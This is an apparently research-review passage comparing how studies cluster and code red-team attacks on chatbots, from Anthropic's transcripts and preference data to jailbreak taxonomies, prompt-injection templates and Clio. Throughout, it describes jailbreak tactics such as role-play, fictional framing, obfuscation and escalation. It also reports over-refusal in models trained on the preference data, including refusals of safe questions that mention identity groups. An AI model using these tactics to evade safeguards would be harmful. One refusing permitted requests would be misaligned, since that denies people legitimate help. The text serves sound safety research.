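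Other choices in the table could lower agreement. Harandizadeh and colleagues cite a transcript in which someone asks how to shame an overweight friend into losing weight. If BERTopic put it in the topic about weight, it counted as discrimination, because the researchers had matched that topic to "insults based on physical characteristics". The human tag "Bullying & harassment" would have made it a malicious use. Both the label and the tag describe the transcript well, but they would have counted as a disagreement in the kappa calculation.

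Using only the first tag makes such cases more common. If a transcript had "Bullying & harassment" first and "Discrimination & injustice" second, the test would have ignored the second tag even though it matched the topic. Counting a match with any tag would have avoided this, but it would also have made chance agreement more likely.

The researchers' table omits the tag "Other", so the tag maps to none of the five classes. Some transcripts with this tag may belong to the hacking topic or the topic about the chatbot, but the test could not show this.

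The result for information hazards depends on a single topic. If the tagged transcripts resemble the rest of the corpus, only about 30 of them belong to that topic, so a few different tags could change kappa noticeably. The topic is also much narrower than the class name suggests, as it consists mainly of requests for addresses, phone numbers and similar details. Harandizadeh and colleagues conclude from the successful attacks that Anthropic's preference model rates information hazards as less harmful than the other two classes, but their evidence on information hazards is about these requests. Ganguli and colleagues checked some of the addresses in the chatbots' replies and found that they were apparently invented, which might partly explain the milder scores.

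A stricter test would have compared the 38 topics with the 20 tags without converting either into broad classes, but the 742 tagged transcripts are too few for that. If 29 per cent of them were outliers, as in the rest of the corpus, about 525 had a topic. That leaves an average of 14 per topic, and only about three for the topic on stabbing.

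## Other groupings of the same attacks, and a hand-coded audit of the replies

The 38 topics came from whole transcripts, including the chatbot's replies. Three other teams used only the attackers' messages and divided them into four, seven and ten groups. Chehbouni and colleagues, the team with ten groups, also hand-coded about 4,200 conversations by how the chatbot replied and judged only 11.8 per cent of them acceptable.

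### Ten clusters of prompts

Chehbouni and colleagues audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers use to train models on human preferences. Each entry pairs two replies to the same conversation and records which one a crowdworker judged better. The "harmless" part has about 42,000 entries. It is separate from the release of 38,961 attacks but came from the same kind of task. At each turn, workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the dataset marks the other as preferred. Because a four-turn attack can yield four comparisons, the entries probably represent fewer than 42,000 separate attacks.

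To see what the workers had asked for, the researchers embedded the prompts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and ran k-means with ten clusters. They do not explain why they chose ten. They gave two clusters names for racist and otherwise offensive language, and three names for theft, drugs and other crimes. Four more cover violence, sexual content, privacy and harmful pranks, and they called the last one "irrelevant". Some of their examples, in paraphrase, are:

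| Cluster | Example |
|---|---|
| Theft | How to rob a petrol station |
| Other illegal activities | How to embezzle money |
| Harmful pranks | How to get a dog high |
| Privacy | A film actor's home address |
| Irrelevant | What noises dinosaurs made |

The irrelevant cluster is a useful find because a list of harms has no category for a question about dinosaurs or about whether time flows only forward. Anthropic let workers decide for themselves what counted as harmful, and some evidently asked questions that would not lead a chatbot to say anything harmful.

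But k-means assigns every prompt to a cluster, so a cluster like this can also collect prompts that fit nowhere else. One of the printed examples is a joke that calls "bodywash" the Hispanic word of the day and then uses it to mean "nobody watched". A reader would probably code it as mocking an accent and group it with the racist language. The embedding may not have captured the joke, which depends on how the word sounds. Deleting the irrelevant cluster as harmless would delete this prompt too.

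### Three codes for the replies

Chehbouni and colleagues then examined the preferred replies. They read 400 conversations, grouped the recurring kinds of response into three categories, and used these to label a random tenth of the harmless data by hand. They accepted the workers' ideas of what was harmful and coded only how the chatbot had dealt with the request.

| Code | What the chatbot did | Share |
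|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful and gave advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Produced nonsense, repeated the request, failed to understand it or asked for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

One worker asked for a list of perverse words, and the chatbot replied with an unfilled placeholder, "one of the words from the list". The worker understandably preferred this to the alternative, but it is a poor example for another model to learn from. About four in five of the preferred replies that were not harmful were harmless only because the chatbot had failed to answer.

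The 43.7 per cent is the share of entries in which even the reply marked as better was harmful, not the rate at which attacks succeeded. Chehbouni and colleagues call such cases an "illusion of choice" because the worker could only pick the less bad of two bad replies.

The way Anthropic collected the data probably made such entries more common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the dataset, explains that choosing the more harmful reply at each turn moved the conversations in a harmful direction. The dataset also omits comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. A worker who saw two equally good refusals would have had little reason to strongly prefer either, so this omission may have removed many acceptable replies.

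### How far the annotators agreed

The annotators were the researchers themselves, and most conversations got only one label. To check agreement, they labelled 400 randomly chosen conversations a second time and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.50.

| Code | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 184 | 183 |
| Harmful | 162 | 170 |
| Acceptable | 54 | 60 |

The second column adds up to 413 rather than 400, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong. With totals like these, chance agreement is about 40 per cent, so a kappa of 0.50 implies that the labels matched in about 70 per cent of cases. Roughly 120 of the 400 conversations must therefore have received two different labels, even though the totals hardly changed.

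Chehbouni and colleagues take the stable totals as a sign of reliability. That is reasonable for the overall shares, because disagreements in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. But stable totals are much weaker evidence that any single label is reliable, which would matter to someone who wanted to remove the harmful entries and train on the rest.

Some disagreements arose because a reply fit two codes but the scheme allowed only one. A chatbot asked for the "gayest" thing it had ever seen offered a definition based on stereotypes, then apologised for not understanding the question. One annotator coded the reply as harmful and the other as unhelpful. The annotators also disagreed about whether a reply criticising the Black Lives Matter movement for being too confrontational was harmful or acceptable.

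The researchers also used their labels to train a program, called a classifier, to code the whole harmless dataset. On conversations held back for testing, it was 81 per cent accurate for harmful replies, 79 per cent for unhelpful ones and 52 per cent for acceptable ones. Its totals for the full dataset were close to those from hand coding, but it would be a poor tool for finding the acceptable replies because it makes so many errors.

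### Why the clusters could not show this

The k-means clustering used only the prompts. If three workers asked for the same actor's address, and one chatbot refused, another misunderstood and a third supplied an address, all three prompts would land in the privacy cluster. Changing the number of clusters or the embedding model would not separate them, because the difference is in the replies.

Clustering the replies might have helped. Weidinger and colleagues' map, which used whole conversations, had one cluster for refusals and another for chatbots unable to respond. But "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and "I'm sorry, I don't understand that" have similar wording, and the audit depends on telling them apart. A person would also have had to decide that the distinction mattered.

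The hand codes, in turn, do not record what the worker asked for. The audit reports clusters and codes separately, so it cannot show whether, for example, the chatbots failed mostly on prompts about drugs or gave harmful answers mostly about race. Labelling each coded conversation with its prompt's cluster would have shown this.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports results in this combined form. It sorts prompts into categories such as illicit and hateful requests, then gives each model a safety score in each category and a separate helpfulness score for its safe replies. A reply can therefore count as both safe and useless, which avoids some of the forced choices in the audit's three codes.

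### What models learned from the preferred replies

Chehbouni and colleagues also tested whether the poor replies affected models trained on them. They trained three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, which had not been through extensive safety training. They then gave them prompts from XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. The results for GPT-2 were:

| Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
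|---|---|---|
| Helpful part only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Full dataset | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| Full dataset without prompts containing identity terms | 23.18% | 49.18% |

After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused most unsafe requests, but also a third of the safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of its outputs, compared with 0.1 per cent after training on only the helpful part. The researchers attribute this to the many preferred replies in which a chatbot had no answer to give.

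Their measure of refusal does not preserve the distinction they had drawn by hand. It searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it counts a confused apology as a refusal. When they asked a Pythia model trained on the full dataset how to terminate a contract, it apologised and said it did not understand the question. Some of the 61 per cent may therefore be failures to understand, and applying the three codes to these outputs by hand could have shown how many.

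The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset, and "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part. A further test put 50 identity terms into the same set of safe questions. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92 per cent of the questions that mentioned African Americans and 30 per cent of those with the word "young". Removing prompts with identity terms from the training data lowered the refusal rate for almost all the groups.

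### Seven classes and a search for weak spots

Two earlier studies used attackers' opening messages to test other models. In *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues at IBM built a set of attack questions called AttaQ. They considered whole conversations awkward to use because it was unclear which turn had succeeded and how much it depended on earlier turns. They took opening messages from attacks that the workers had rated as successful, scored the chatbots' answers with a separate preference model and kept the 500 questions whose answers scored worst. Language models wrote the remaining questions, some based on a list of 94 crimes on Wikipedia.

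The seven classes in AttaQ, which include violence, deception, discrimination and substance abuse, are labels rather than clusters. The researchers labelled a small set of questions, trained a program to label the rest from their gte-large embeddings, and reviewed the results. They acknowledge that many attacks belong to several classes and that multiple labels might have suited them better.

Clustering came in at the next stage, when the researchers looked for groups of similar questions that a given model answered badly. They gave each answer a harmlessness score from 0 to 1. Their preferred algorithm begins with every question in its own cluster and repeatedly considers merging the two closest clusters. It allows the merger only if the scores are similar enough:

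increase in spread = (n₁ + n₂) × variance of the combined scores − (n₁ × variance₁ + n₂ × variance₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions in the two clusters, which can merge only if the increase is below 0.01. Suppose two questions about stealing a car are close together in the embedding space. If their answers score 0.10 and 0.12, the increase is 0.0002 and the questions merge. If the answers score 0.10 and 0.90, the increase is 0.32 and the questions stay apart, however similar their wording.

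Using an automatic harm score for each reply brings the replies into the grouping without embedding their text, so the same questions can form different clusters for different models. Each cluster then contains similar questions that drew similarly harmful answers from one model, a pattern that neither the ten prompt clusters nor the three reply codes can show. The clusters still depend on the automatic score, and Kour and colleagues note that their model's scores reflected helpfulness as well as harm.

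They used the adjusted Rand index to measure how closely the five most vulnerable clusters for each of five models matched the seven classes. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is the match expected by chance. Their algorithm scored between 0.16 and 0.33. On one model it scored lower than a simpler method, 0.16 to 0.18, although they say it had the highest score for every model.

Clustering was meant to find weak spots, which Kour and colleagues expect to cross the boundaries between classes. A low score is therefore not necessarily a failure, and it is odd to count a closer match with the classes in the algorithm's favour.

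A language model generated the cluster names from a few varied examples. One is named "How can I steal without getting caught?", although the printed examples include a plan to play humiliating pranks on a rival at work until they quit.

### Four groups and the elbow method

In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) tested whether language models give less toxic answers after discussing them with other models. They took their prompts from the 5 per cent of conversations in Anthropic's release with the highest harmlessness scores. A high score on Anthropic's scale means a less harmful reply, but they describe the prompts as known to elicit toxic responses, so they may have meant the lowest scores.

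To see which attacks worked on which model, they embedded the prompts with all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and ran k-means. They chose the number of clusters by the elbow method, which means finding the point after which extra clusters do little to reduce the sum of squared distances that k-means is designed to minimise. They could not simply choose the lowest sum, because it falls as the number of clusters grows and reaches zero when every text has its own cluster.

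The four toy requests from the start of this reference, two deceptions and two insults, give a clear elbow:

| Clusters | Sum of squared distances | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.04 |

The method picks two clusters. With real prompts the curve may bend gradually, and two researchers could place the elbow differently. The elbow also shows only where adding clusters stops making the groups of embeddings much tighter, not how many categories a study needs. Chern and colleagues tried one to ten clusters, so their search could not have produced 38 topics. They settled on four, which they named after looking at the prompts: insults and other emotional harm, physical violence, violations of privacy, and unlawful activities.

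They then averaged the toxicity of each model's answers by cluster. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was most toxic in response to insults (0.164) and least toxic on privacy (0.057), while Meta's Llama-2-7b was most toxic on privacy (0.354). Both models are long out of date, but the contrast shows how an average over all attacks can hide a model's weakness to one kind of attack.

The scores came from Perspective API, a common toxicity classifier, so a low score does not mean that an answer was safe. Llama-2-7b scored only 0.077 on unlawful activities, but polite instructions for a burglary might score just as low. Kour and colleagues found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between their harmlessness scores and a measure of hate, abuse and profanity in the same answers. The audit's annotators would have coded a courteous answer to a criminal request as harmful.

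### The groupings side by side

The table adds the 38 topics from Harandizadeh and colleagues and the 20 tags from Ganguli and colleagues.

| Groups | Texts | Embedding model | Who named the groups | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clusters (Chern and colleagues) | Opening messages, selected by harmlessness score | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | The researchers, after clustering | Compare the toxicity of models' answers |
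| 7 classes (Kour and colleagues) | 500 opening messages with very harmful answers, plus generated questions | gte-large | The researchers, before a program applied the labels | Build a test set |
| 10 clusters (Chehbouni and colleagues) | Prompts from the related preference dataset | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | The researchers, after clustering | Learn what workers considered harmful |
| 38 topics (Harandizadeh and colleagues) | All 38,961 whole transcripts | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Software listed keywords, and the researchers matched them to existing labels | Compare harmlessness scores across types of risk |
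| 20 tags (Ganguli and colleagues) | A sample of 1,000 whole transcripts | None | The research team, before reviewers applied them | Describe the harms that attackers sought |

Violence, personal information and hateful or insulting language appear in all five groupings. Drugs have a separate group in every grouping except the one with four clusters, where they presumably fall under unlawful activities. These subjects recur when the embedding model, the algorithm and the choice of texts change, which is better evidence that they are distinct parts of the data than any single clustering could give. The seven classes and the 20 tags add weaker evidence, because people chose those labels in advance and would have included violence and drugs on almost any list.

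Other subjects appear only when the groups are small. One of the ten clusters covers racist language, while the 38 topics include race as well as gay and transgender people (659 transcripts), women (476), Jewish people (428), religion (261) and Muslims (238). The topics also separate kinds of violence, such as assault (508), disposing of a body (358) and kidnapping (166). Checking how a model treats a particular religion requires the finer division, but an average over four broad groups is easier to report and uses more examples per group.

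Using more groups does not always reveal more. Irrelevant prompts have their own cluster among the ten, but none of the 38 topics isolates them. Similar prompts may be split between the large topic of chat with the chatbot and the outliers.

The choice of texts probably explains some of these differences. Kour and colleagues kept only questions that had drawn very harmful answers, which would have removed most questions about dinosaurs before clustering. Whole transcripts include the chatbots' replies, and the preference dataset can contain the same attack several times. To isolate the effect of the number of groups, a researcher would have to cluster the same opening messages with the same embedding model and change only that number.

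## Subject and tactic: what attack clusters group together

Researchers who clustered Anthropic's attacks mostly named the clusters after subjects, such as theft, drugs or race. Weidinger and colleagues' creative writing cluster is a partial exception, but its name also mentions sexually explicit material. The insults beginning with a given letter also form their own group, but they come from a template that repeats the same words. Neither case shows that clustering can sort attacks by tactic.

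### Why subjects dominate an embedding

The subject of an attack usually runs through the whole transcript, while the tactic may take up a single clause. A 15-word framing gets only 5 per cent of the weight in a plain average over the words of a 300-word conversation.

Clustering should find role-play more easily than gradual escalation, because role-play has more effect on a transcript's wording. A chatbot that agrees to play a character may write all its replies in that character's voice, so the whole transcript reads like fiction. Persistence and gradual escalation have no special vocabulary, and a reader recognises them from the order of the requests.

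How embedding models are trained probably adds to the problem, since for most purposes two texts about theft are similar even if one is a story. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK* that a general-purpose model places texts by topic and domain, which may not match how an attack is built.

### A test on attack templates

Damianakis and Psounis measured how well clusters of prompt injection attacks match the way the attacks are built. In prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions that an AI application is supposed to follow. The researchers classified attacks by "construction", a category close to tactic that covers how the text is built but not what it requests or how it reaches the model. Their scheme has six classes and 34 techniques. A language model assigned the labels, and on 300 attacks its technique labels matched the first author's with an F1 of 0.92.

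The clustering test used 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, with the attackers' requests removed. K-means sorted embeddings of the templates into 33 clusters, which were then compared with the combinations of techniques in the labels. The main measure was adjusted mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings overlap only as much as chance would produce and 1 when they are identical.

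| Grouping | Agreement with the technique labels |
|---|---|
| Clusters from the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.26 |
| Clusters from the embedding model F2LLM-v2-14B | 0.36 |
| The benchmark each template came from | 0.40 |
| Clusters from F2LLM-v2-14B, instructed to represent construction | 0.51 |

Without the instruction, the clusters matched the techniques less well than a simple sorting by source did. Clusters of whole transcripts would presumably match them even less well, because whole transcripts contain the requests that Damianakis and Psounis removed. The instruction helped considerably, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer an embedding towards tactics, as *One note in three* tried to steer its embedding towards types of failure.

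Even with the instruction, wording strongly influenced the clusters. In a ten-cluster version, pairs of templates that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks shared a cluster only 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for random pairs from the whole collection. Two of the largest clusters had the same main techniques, a plain command and added emphasis, but one came from a single benchmark and the other mainly from two different ones.

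Within a benchmark, the clusters matched technique much better. Pairs of templates with the same techniques shared a cluster 98 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for pairs with different techniques. One benchmark uses the same 400 tool names throughout, and its 2,000 templates divided into three clusters according to technique. So embeddings contain information about tactics, but differences in subject and wording can obscure it. Clustering the attacks on one subject at a time might reveal more of it.

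HDBSCAN did badly on this task. It labelled 70 per cent of the templates as outliers with the plain F2LLM embeddings and 81 per cent with Qwen's. With the instructed embeddings, it labelled only 7 per cent as outliers but put the rest into two clusters.

The test provides limited evidence about red-team corpora. It uses templates rather than conversations, and these were often written in batches for a benchmark, which makes the wording within each source unusually uniform. The test also measures only how well the clusters reflect techniques, not how well they reflect subjects.

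### Twelve strategies from interviews

Inie and colleagues learned about tactics by interviewing attackers in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking (getting a model past its restrictions), then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The 28 participants' employers included a cannabis farm, Microsoft and Google. After the first interview, the researchers also asked participants to demonstrate an attack, because concrete examples made the conversation more productive.

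The recordings totalled nearly 27 hours. Two researchers coded the first three interviews together. One of the interviewees then joined them as a coder, and the three divided the next ten interviews among themselves, each coding their share alone. They coded two more together, discussed their differences and wrote descriptions of many of the tags. The first author coded the remaining 13. So 23 of the 28 interviews had a single coder, and the taxonomy therefore depends heavily on individual judgement, although the joint rounds gave the coders a shared understanding of the tags.

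To build the taxonomy, the researchers reread 190 passages tagged "strategy" and 134 tagged "tool" and compared the approaches in them. They sorted the approaches into concrete techniques and broader strategies, then returned to the passages to check that their descriptions fitted what people had said. They took most of the technique names from the participants' own words and made up the strategy names themselves.

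The table lists all 12 strategies. The last column is an inference about what each category would leave in a single transcript.

| Category | Strategies | Likely trace in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encode, prompt injection, stylizing | Unusual characters, formats or wording |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation, Socratic questioning | Arguments or leading questions, sometimes over several turns |
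| Possible worlds | Emulations, world building | An invented setting with its own rules |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres, re-storying, roleplaying | A genre, a plot or a character |
| Stratagems | Scattershot, meta-prompting | Sometimes none |

Scattershot is the hardest tactic to find in a corpus because it consists of repeated attempts. If each attempt is a separate transcript, each looks like an ordinary request, and only a record of who wrote the transcripts and when could connect them.

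The strategies also overlap. One technique appears under both "code and encode" and "prompt injection", so the list's 35 entries include only 34 different names. This overlap is fine in a grounded theory but would be a problem for a clustering algorithm that puts each text in exactly one group.

Inie and colleagues mostly avoid saying how many participants used a strategy. They argue that a way of attacking a model counts even if only one practitioner uses it. By contrast, a clustering algorithm with a minimum cluster size can't form a group from a tactic that appears only once. The interviews are therefore better for finding rare tactics, but they don't show how common any tactic is.

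### What transcripts cannot show about attackers

Inie and colleagues define red teaming by five characteristics. It seeks a model's limits, has no malicious intent, is manual, is a team effort, and involves what they call an alchemist mindset, in which people mix things without quite knowing why they work. A reader of transcripts might recognise the search for limits and perhaps the trial and error, but the absence of malice and the teamwork came from the interviews.

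Most of the participants attacked models for fun. Others were curious, worried about the harm the models might do, looking for work, or pleased by the attention their posts received. Any of them might write the same request for a crime plan as someone who intended to commit the crime. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to anything illegal, so the interviews are not conclusive evidence of good intentions.

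Participants copied and adapted each other's prompts from Twitter, Reddit and group chats, and some professional red-teamers built their collections the same way. Anyone counting attacks could therefore mistake a cluster of 50 similar attacks by different people for 50 independent discoveries, even if they all came from one popular post.

Anthropic's crowdworkers were a different group, who worked for pay and mostly before this community formed. They may have mentioned a tactic in the plans they wrote before each attack, but they are unlikely to have explained why they thought of it. Some strategies from the interviews may also be rare in the 2022 corpus, so clustering that corpus could miss them even if the method works as intended.

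### Separating the tactic before clustering

Separating subjects from tactics before computing embeddings can keep the subjects from dominating the clusters. Jiang and colleagues did this with material from the internet for WildTeaming, a red-teaming method they published in 2024, producing one collection of plain harmful requests and another of tactics. They clustered the tactics separately and presented the 15 largest categories, which include fictitious scenarios and assigning the model a personality.

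*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reused these collections of 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. WildTeaming combined requests with tactics at random, whereas the newer system learns from earlier results which combinations are likely to succeed. It can run in a cautious setting that keeps exploring widely, or an aggressive one that concentrates on what has worked.

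The researchers then ran HDBSCAN on the successful attacks against one model, Llama-3-70B, clustering the requests and the tactics separately with at least 15 texts per cluster. In the cautious setting, the system had succeeded with 1,321 different requests and 1,414 different tactics. The requests formed 14 clusters, on subjects such as fraud, mental health and privacy violations. The tactics formed nine families, including fictitious framing, role-playing and obfuscation.

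The system represents texts with all-mpnet-base-v2, the embedding model that Harandizadeh and colleagues used on Anthropic's transcripts. The cluster analysis probably used the same embeddings. If so, a model that grouped whole transcripts mainly by subject could also group tactics when given only the tactics, and the choice of text would matter more than the choice of model.

WildTeaming's researchers had already separated subject from tactic when they split the attacks, so the clustering did not discover that distinction. Deciding which words belong to the request and which to the tactic is a kind of coding, and it can go wrong, for example when a story's plot is both the disguise and the harmful content.

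The nine families describe only what worked on one model, so they don't show what attackers usually try. Zymet and colleagues note that their clusters reflect the categories in WildTeaming, but this is weak confirmation because both analyses used the same collection of tactics.

Separating requests from tactics also let the researchers compare how varied each remained. Against another model, Mistral-7B, the requests gradually became less varied under the aggressive setting, but every 500 successful attacks still included about 480 different tactics. Zymet and colleagues suggest that their target models have defences against certain kinds of request but not necessarily against certain kinds of tactic. The count alone is not enough to show this, because 480 differently worded tactics could all be forms of role-play. Counting how many of the nine families they came from would be a better test.

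### Subtracting the request

Another approach is to compare a model's internal representations of the same request with and without its framing. Subtracting one from the other should cancel most of the subject and leave mainly the effect of the framing. In this invented example, each representation has two numbers:

| Request | Plain | In a story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged sick note | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.3, −0.1) |
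| An insult | (0.2, −0.7) | (0.5, −0.8) | (0.3, −0.1) |

The two requests in a story have a cosine similarity of about −0.52, so a clustering algorithm would probably separate them. But the difference between the versions with and without the story is identical for both requests, so the two differences would end up in the same cluster. Differences from real transcripts would match less closely, because a framing can change a request's meaning, and added length can change its representation regardless of the tactic.

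The method needs a plain version of every request, which a red-team corpus seldom has. Some transcripts contain one because the attacker asks plainly, gets a refusal and then tries again with a story. For the others, a person or a program would have to write the plain version, which again requires deciding what counts as the request.

### A taxonomy organised by mechanism

The benchmarking organisation MLCommons avoided the problem by having people sort attacks by mechanism. MLCommons (2026) criticises existing jailbreak tests for relying on informal collections of attacks and grouping them by outcome. Its own taxonomy covers single-message attacks and leaves harms to a separate list, since the same mechanism can serve many harmful requests.

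Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) built a hierarchy of attack categories for *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They searched academic databases, code repositories and online lists for attacks made public between 2015 and 2025. They drafted the hierarchy from earlier taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge, then tried to place each attack in it. When an attack fitted several categories or none, they first tightened the definitions, and they split or merged categories only if that failed. After each change they placed all the attacks again, and they stopped when every attack had exactly one place.

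This repeated comparison resembles grounded theory, but it began with a draft and a rule that no attack may have two labels. Maple and colleagues also left out prompts that combine several mechanisms without a dominant one, which makes labels easier to reproduce but excludes some interesting attacks. Such combinations may be common. Of the templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, 62 per cent belonged to more than one of their six classes, though partly because the class for direct instructions is so broad that it covers nearly everything.

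The finished taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it with a prevalence figure for each mechanism. This figure is the mechanism's share of the evidence used to build the taxonomy, and does not measure how often people try the mechanism or how often it works. The builders collected reusable types of attack, so a prompt that thousands of people copied could count once. They also added examples in later rounds to fill gaps, which may have raised the share of mechanisms that the literature had neglected.

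Damianakis and Psounis show how much the prevalence of a tactic depends on the source of the attacks. Obfuscation appeared in 5 per cent of their benchmark templates but in 69 per cent of a sample from a competition whose entrants could adapt to live defences. Scenario framing, which includes fiction and personas, appeared in 14 per cent of the templates and 4 per cent of the competition sample. Reports of how common a tactic is should therefore describe the attackers and their targets.

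*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) presents another hand-built taxonomy, with seven families, which combines earlier classifications and refines them with attacks from a red-teaming challenge. The paper also reports how common and how successful the types of attack were in that challenge. Because those figures describe actual attempts, they are closer to what most readers would understand by prevalence, though only for the people who took part.

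The MLCommons benchmark also tests subject and tactic independently. It presents eight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, both plainly and with jailbreak attacks applied. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent for the plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack. Because the requests were the same, their subjects cannot explain the increase, although errors by the automated judges may have affected its size. Pairs like these would be ideal for the subtraction method, but MLCommons withholds the prompts to prevent misuse and stop developers from training on them.

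### Where the computed and hand-built families match

The table matches three of the computed families with categories from the hand-built taxonomies, going by their names and definitions.

| Computed family | Inie and colleagues | MLCommons taxonomy | *Guarding the Guardrails* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious framing | World building, switching genres, re-storying | Composition & Ordering | Impersonation Attacks & Fictional Scenarios |
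| Role-playing | Roleplaying | Overt Carriers | Impersonation Attacks & Fictional Scenarios |
| Obfuscation | Code and encode | Perturbation, Encoding Abuse | Encoding & Obfuscation |

All three computed families have a counterpart in every taxonomy, but the boundaries differ. MLCommons divides obfuscation into changes of wording or spelling and changes of encoding, while the clustering produced a single obfuscation family. MLCommons also separates role-play from other kinds of invented context, which *Guarding the Guardrails* groups together.

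Inie and colleagues observe that most categories in later taxonomies overlap with theirs, and take this as support for their findings. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 schemes and concluded that no two categorise how attacks are constructed in the same way. Both findings can be right, since people may recognise the same tactics but set the boundaries between them differently.

The overlapping sources are also not fully independent. The interviewees shared their attacks openly, WildTeaming collected tactics from the internet, and MLCommons searched public lists of jailbreaks. Well-known tactics such as role-play would turn up in all of these places, so we can infer little from the matches about tactics that nobody publicised.

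The clearest difference concerns attacks that develop over a conversation. Inie and colleagues include escalation, in which an attacker asks for a little more at each turn, but MLCommons excludes it because its taxonomy covers only single messages. Anthropic's corpus contains many multi-turn conversations, so a study that applied the MLCommons categories to it would have to add codes for how an attack changes after each reply.

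## Language models that name clusters and write codes

Hand coders can sort transcripts by any distinction they care about, but they usually read only a sample. Clustering covers the whole corpus but tends to sort it by subject. A language model might offer both advantages, because it can read every transcript and a researcher can tell it in ordinary words what to look for, such as how an attacker reacted to a refusal. Some researchers have a model summarise each conversation and name the resulting clusters. Others give it a codebook and have it label each transcript.

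### How Clio builds and names clusters

In 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without staff having to read the conversations. It works in four steps:

1. Extract facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program computes simple ones, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model reads the conversation and answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details.
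2. Embed the answers and cluster them. The embedding model is all-mpnet-base-v2, which Harandizadeh and colleagues also used, and the algorithm is k-means. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because it could reveal how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed.
3. Name each cluster. A stronger model sees 50 random answers from the cluster and the 50 nearest answers outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should fit the first set and not the second.
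4. Build a hierarchy. The model proposes broader categories for neighbourhoods of about 40 similar clusters, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category, and renames the categories to fit what ended up in them. It repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse.

The number of clusters shrinks by the same ratio at each level:

ratio = (clusters at the top / clusters at the bottom)^(1 / (levels − 1))

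In a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the ratio of each level's cluster count to that of the level below is (10 / 1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 clusters.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, including $45 for the first step. At that rate, a run on Anthropic's 2022 attacks would cost about $19.

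The first step is the main departure from earlier clustering. BERTopic looks for keywords after it has grouped the transcripts, whereas Clio's model writes a sentence about each conversation beforehand, and the embedding represents only that sentence. A researcher can therefore change what the clusters are about by changing the question. Tamkin and colleagues mention asking about the user's prompting style instead of the topic. For the sick-note transcript, two questions might produce these invented answers:

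| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What does the user want? | A forged sick note for a school |
| How does the user try to get it? | By putting the request in a story and, after a refusal, arguing that fiction deceives nobody |

The second answer mentions neither the school nor the note, so k-means could group it with the rude rhyme for a character in a play. But if the first model leaves the story out of its one-sentence answer, no later step can restore it, because the model that names the clusters isn't given the transcripts.

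### How well the summaries and clusters held up

Tamkin and colleagues had people review summaries of 200 conversations and the titles of nearly 200 clusters. Half the conversations were random, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half. The researchers also tested the system on conversations that Claude had written about known categories.

| Check | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or harmful conversations |
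|---|---|---|
| Summary was accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster title was accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Synthetic conversation reached the right category | 94% | 84% |

The summaries failed mostly on long conversations that covered several topics. The model left out some of the requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. Poor titles for flagged clusters tended to be too general about the type of harm. On average, 3 per cent of a cluster's members did not clearly belong to it.

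The synthetic test used about 19,500 ordinary conversations in 20 categories and a similar number of harmful ones in 18, spread over 15 languages. Tamkin and colleagues give several likely reasons for the lower score on harmful conversations. Claude was evasive both when writing them, which made the test data worse, and when processing them. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. The researchers do not separate these effects, so the ten-point drop only roughly indicates how much evasiveness matters.

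These are good scores, but the tasks were easier than coding from scratch. Reviewers judged whether a summary was accurate, so one that omitted the attacker's tactic could still pass. In the synthetic test, Clio was given the top-level categories and did not have to discover them. When it created its own categories, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a category a human reader would be unlikely to choose.

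### Misuse that the classifiers missed

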